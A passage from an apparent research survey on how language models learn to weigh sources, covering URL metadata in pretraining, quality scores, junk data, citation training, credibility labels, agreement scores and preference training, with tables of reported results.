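| Believes one source and rejects the other | 100% | 0% | 0.350 |

The reader who ignores the names is 75 per cent confident and right 75 per cent of the time, so examiners who checked only overall calibration would find no fault. They have to check calibration for each source separately. The reader who sorts sources into good and bad does worst, because even the worse source is right more than half the time.

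In other test items, evaluators would give the model a confirming report, tell it where the report came from, and compare the change in the model's confidence with the change that Bayes' rule requires.

### Web addresses in pretraining

Metadata conditioning means training a model on documents with information about their origin attached. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90 per cent of training. They left the names out for the last 10 per cent, so that the model would also work without them. If $c$ is the address, the model maximises

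$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

in the first stage. It can use the address to predict the text but never has to predict the address itself.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 on ten tests of knowledge and common sense. An ordinary model scored 55.7 after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses in the training text until the end of training, the average fell to 50.3, because the test questions came without them. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

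Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, reported a larger reduction in training data with a different schedule. They included full web addresses with all documents except 10 per cent, which were spread evenly through training. Their model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Coarse quality scores and broad labels for topic and format gave no such benefit. They also found no gain from Gao and colleagues' schedule, perhaps because their data and tests were different.

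A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that the problem was that the quality scores were too coarse. The coarse version had three levels, while the fine one ran from about 25 to 50. With fine scores, the model again needed only 60 billion tokens to match the performance of training on 100 billion. The table gives average scores on nine tests after 100 billion tokens.

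| Placed before each document in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Domain only (en.wikipedia.org) | 47.2 |
| Rest of the address only (wiki/Metadata) | 46.9 |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 |
| Fine quality score | 47.3 |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7 |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3 |

A 40 per cent reduction in training corresponds to a gain of only about one point, because the scores were rising slowly by then. Giving the model both the address and the fine quality score helped early in training, but by the end it worked no better than giving it neither.

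### Learned trust or learned topic

The gains from addresses could mean that the model learned which sites to trust, or only what sort of text each site contains. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing every domain name with a random string. The average stayed at 56.7, so the gains didn't depend on the meaning of names like "wikipedia". This doesn't rule out learned trust, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models can learn how far to trust random tags from the documents they accompany.

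A stronger reason to doubt it is that short topic labels, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well as addresses (56.6), even though the labels don't identify a document's publisher. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may give priority to useful groups of documents, or that it may simply organise what it learns by group without distinguishing good groups from bad ones.

After training, the model's performance also changed with the web address in its prompt. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9 when the question followed the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, 53.6 when it followed that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, and 54.7 with no address. The model had evidently learned something about how the two sites differ, but a good predictor of web text should imitate 4chan after seeing its address, and so give worse answers, even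 if it has learned nothing about whether the site's claims are true.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict a document's quality score from a language model's internal activity. The classifiers did best on models trained with web addresses or fine-grained quality scores. The scores come from a program that learned to reproduce a Llama 3 model's ratings of hundreds of thousands of pages. They measure educational value rather than accuracy, so a clear, well-organised lesson with a wrong date in it could score highly.

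None of these experiments had reliable and unreliable sites contradict each other and then tested which version the model accepted. The closest test is TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Training with site addresses raised Gao and colleagues' score on it from 35.2 to 38.5, but ordinary training on more text raised it to 37.8. The evidence so far can be explained at least as well by models learning the topics and style of each site as by models learning which sites to trust.

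### Short prompts

Metadata can also harm a model. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used artificial languages so that they knew exactly what the metadata revealed. Each sequence followed one of 32 grammars, defined by five two-way choices of rules. In half the training sequences, metadata revealed none, some or all of these choices. The researchers then gave the model the start of a new sequence, without metadata, and checked whether its continuation was grammatical.

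| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Higuchi and colleagues found that models trained on full metadata were bad at inferring the grammar from a few tokens, probably because the metadata had so often supplied it. With a five-token prompt, such a model never produced a grammatical sequence. Performance recovered with longer prompts, which contained enough clues to the grammar.

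Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi saw a milder version of this on real text. Their model's advantage from addresses was 1.1 points when the prompt included five worked examples, but only 0.2 points without them. This matters for trust because a user may paste in two sentences from an unnamed page, and a model trained with addresses might be worse than an ordinary one at guessing what kind of source they came from.

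### Junk data

The idea of putting domain names in front of documents comes largely from an experiment on storing facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people and measured how many bits of information the models stored. Each birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities (12 months, 28 days and 200 years), so storing one takes about 16 bits. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

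Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven-eighths of the training text junk. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the amount that models stored could fall by a factor of 20. When a special token marked the start of every useful document, the amount fell only by a factor of 2. After 300 exposures with the token, a model stored as much as after 100 exposures with no junk. The researchers never indicated what the token meant, but the model learned to prioritize the text it marked. They suggest that domain names could serve the same purpose in web text.

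The junk, however, consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people rather than false claims. There were so many people that most of them appeared at most once. When Allen-Zhu and Li drew the junk from only 1,000 people, whose facts recurred often, it did not harm the learning of useful facts. The token therefore marked text whose facts would recur. A model might give the same priority to the domain names of propaganda sites that constantly repeat one another.

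Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, question whether developers need to remove poor text. They compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl's web archive with five filtered versions, one of which kept only 2.1 per cent of the text. A model with 15 million parameters did better when trained on most of the filtered versions, however long the training lasted. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered sample, as measured by how well they predicted text from three cleaner collections. Even documents with their words in random order could help a model of that size if it trained for long enough.

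This conflicts less with Allen-Zhu and Li's result than it seems to, because the damage from junk in their experiment also shrank with training. A model trained with junk for 1,000 exposures stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than one trained without junk for 100 exposures. Large models can tolerate poor text, but they need much more computation to do so. Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would stop helping once training used about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs.

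A model that tolerates junk in its training data can still learn well-written falsehoods. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model which reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. They argue that such text is rare, and had GPT-5 mini check whether web pages matching exam questions in four subjects supported or contradicted the correct answers. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. In medical genetics, the averages were 2.80 and 0.23. But few people have a motive to spread errors about astronomy exam questions, and the ratio could be quite different for a disputed election or a new drug.

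Their explanation of the tolerance also suggests its limit. A large enough model can handle good and bad text with separate internal components, so the bad text doesn't interfere. The mathematical version of this argument assumes that the kinds of text are perfectly distinguishable, but a fluent false article is harder to tell from a fluent true one than random letters are from prose. Putting an address in front of each article might make the two distinguishable, though neither Mohri and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tested this.

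### Teaching a model to cite its training documents

Source-aware training gives up on making the model judge sources and tries to make it name them. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave a small open model, TinyLlama, 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each had an identifier made from the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The training had two stages:

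1. The model continued its pretraining on all the documents, with the identifiers inserted in the text.
2. It practised answering questions and citing the right identifier, using only half of the documents.

The researchers tested the model on the other half. With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3 per cent of those. Putting the identifier only once, at the start or end of the document, worked poorly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found almost the reverse for trust, where the tag had to come before the claim. A model apparently needs the source first to discount a claim as it learns it, but needs the source after each fact to recall where the fact came from.

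Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80 per cent longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Another method took less compute. It placed the identifier once at the end and had the model recite the rest of the document before citing it. Both methods also needed several versions of each document with the sentences in different orders.

In these documents, every fact appeared in only one place and nothing contradicted it, so the model never had to weigh one source against another. It would cite an unreliable source as readily as a reliable one. The method helps the user, who can look up the citation and judge the source. Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by applying it only to sources that developers already consider reliable, such as Wikipedia, but users would then have no citations for the claims that most need checking.

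### Credibility labels in the input

Developers can also label documents when the model reads them, without changing pretraining. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) marked each retrieved document as high, medium or low in credibility. Existing models made limited use of these labels, so the researchers fine-tuned three of them on about 15,000 examples. For each example, they gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and it wrote an explanation that took the labels into account. The three models learned to produce these explanations.

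For one test, Pan and colleagues collected 480 questions from news quizzes and had language models write fake news articles supporting wrong answers. The table shows accuracy when three-quarters of the articles were fake.

| Model | No labels | Labels, no training | Labels and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |

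Some of the gain came from practice with this type of question. A Llama-2-7B model trained on the same questions without labels or explanations scored 38.3 per cent when given labels in the test.

The labels came from a formula. With levels from 1 (low) to 3 (high), let $R$ be how well a document matches the question, $T$ its age, $\tau$ an age limit and $S$ the reliability of its source. Then

$$\text{credibility} = \min\big(\max(R - \lfloor T/\tau \rfloor,\, 1),\; S\big).$$

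A highly relevant article from a reputable site gets a 3 when new and a 2 once it has passed the age limit. A fake article gets a 1 however relevant it is, because $S$ is 1 for the fake articles, which the researchers had commissioned themselves and so could label correctly. The test shows that a model can learn to follow correct labels, which is useful, but the method still requires someone to produce those labels.

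Pan and colleagues assigned the labels in their training examples by the retriever's relevance score, not by accuracy. Relevance is also the cue that the models in Wan and colleagues' study followed too closely. Pan and colleagues' models still responded correctly when the labels reflected a source's reliability, because they had learned to give less weight to a document labelled "low" regardless of who assigned the label or why. Pan and colleagues also found that labelling doubtful documents worked better than discarding them, since a mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken removal.

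Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, produce the scores automatically from agreement among the retrieved documents. Their method represents each document by an embedding and imagines an unseen true document that most of the others resemble. A document's credibility is 1 divided by its expected squared distance from that true document. Nobody can measure this distance directly, but if documents differ from the truth in unrelated ways, their distances from one another reveal it. With $\delta_{ij}$ for the squared distance between documents $i$ and $j$, the squared distance of document 1 from the truth is

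$$a_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_{12} + \delta_{13} - \delta_{23}).$$

Suppose documents 1 and 2 are 2 apart and each is 5 from document 3. Then $a_1$ and $a_2$ are 1 and $a_3$ is 4, so the first two documents get a credibility of 1 and the third gets 0.25. If document 2 is an exact copy of document 1, $\delta_{12}$ falls to 0, and so do $a_1$ and $a_2$, which gives both documents infinite credibility. Averaging over more documents would reduce this effect, but the method still rewards copying, because a copy's errors aren't independent of the original's.

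The scores helped in most of Adila and colleagues' tests. Putting them in the prompt raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on questions that require several documents from 43 to 50 per cent, but lowered Gemma-7B's from 26.6 to 22.6. The researchers acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half the documents are unreliable, and consider such cases rare. They may be rare on average, but in a data void most of the documents are unreliable.

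A model can also rate the documents itself. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle conflicting evidence, treats all documents as equally reliable. The paper also reports a small trial in which a model assessed how trustworthy each document was before rewriting its answers, but the score on TruthfulQA rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Creating and removing a preference

The experiments so far add information about sources. In October 2026, Song and colleagues showed that training can create a preference without anyone intending it. They used direct preference optimisation, a common form of fine-tuning in which a model sees two responses to a request and learns to favour the better one, $y^+$, over the worse one, $y^-$. The loss is

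$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives a response, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this training, $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls whenever the better response gains on the worse one, whatever feature the model uses to pick it out.

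Song and colleagues used examples in which each response selected one of two products, and the better response selected the one that met more of the user's requirements. They attached invented shop names, such as Kelto and Varnis, to the products and varied how often a chosen shop had the better one. After 5,000 examples, they tested three models on pairs of products that met the requirements equally well.

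| How often the shop had the better product in training | How often models chose it between equal products |
|---|---|
| 50% | 49.4–51.0% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% |

The models could have got every training example right by comparing the products with the request. They also learned to use the name, and kept using it when it no longer helped. The same could happen with factual answers. If human raters prefer well-sourced answers, and those answers happen to cite a few famous newspapers, a model may learn to favour the newspapers' names.

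The same training can remove a preference. Before it, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 53.7 to 62.7 per cent of pairs of equal products. After training in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it in 49.7 to 51.9 per cent. After training in which Amazon had the better product only 20 per cent of the time, they chose it in 17.7 to 25.3 per cent. The general instruction that a site's address had no bearing on price hardly changed models' choices.

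Training on balanced data makes a model neutral between sources, whereas a calibrated model would trust the more honest sources more. If one shop really does describe its goods more honestly, a model trained to ignore its name has lost a valid cue. This loss matters little when all of a product's merits are visible, but more when the model can't check the shop's claims.

### Who supplies the judgement

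| Method | Cue it changes | What it leaves untouched | Who judges reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses in pretraining | The site's name | The accuracy of the pages | Nobody directly; any judgement comes from patterns in the corpus |
| Quality scores in pretraining | A score for educational value | Errors in well-written pages | A language model whose ratings a classifier copies |
| Special token on useful text | The token | False claims in the marked text | The developer who decides what to mark |
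| Source-aware training | The link between a fact and its document | The weight the model gives the document | The user who looks up the citation |
| Credibility labels | A label in the input | What the model already believes about sources | Whoever assigns the labels |
| Agreement scores | Similarity to the other documents | Copying | The majority of the retrieved documents |
| Preference training | The source's name | Names missing from the training pairs | Whoever decides which response is better |

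None of these methods starts from a count of how often a source has been right. Preference training could be adapted to use one, since its results depend directly on how often each name accompanies the better answer. Developers could attribute true and false claims to each source in proportion to its measured accuracy in each subject, using claims that the model can't check so that the name is the only evidence. They would have to reward the model by its Brier score, since rewarding only its choice between two answers would teach it to always choose the answer from the more accurate source.

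The training set would also need examples in which independent sources confirm a claim, as well as examples in which one source copies another. The set used to train Gemma-3-4B to disregard a repeated table had no independent confirmations. Some sources should appear only in the test, each with its track record stated, to show whether the model has learned to use track records or has only memorised a ranking of the sources in its training set.

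Measuring accuracy takes the most work. If fact-checkers examine 100 randomly chosen claims from a site and find 90 correct, its true rate could plausibly lie between 84 and 96 per cent. To distinguish a site that is 90 per cent accurate from one that is 85 per cent accurate, they would need to check more than 300 claims from each, and repeat the work for every subject. For a new site with only a handful of checked articles, the estimate would have to start from the average for similar sites.
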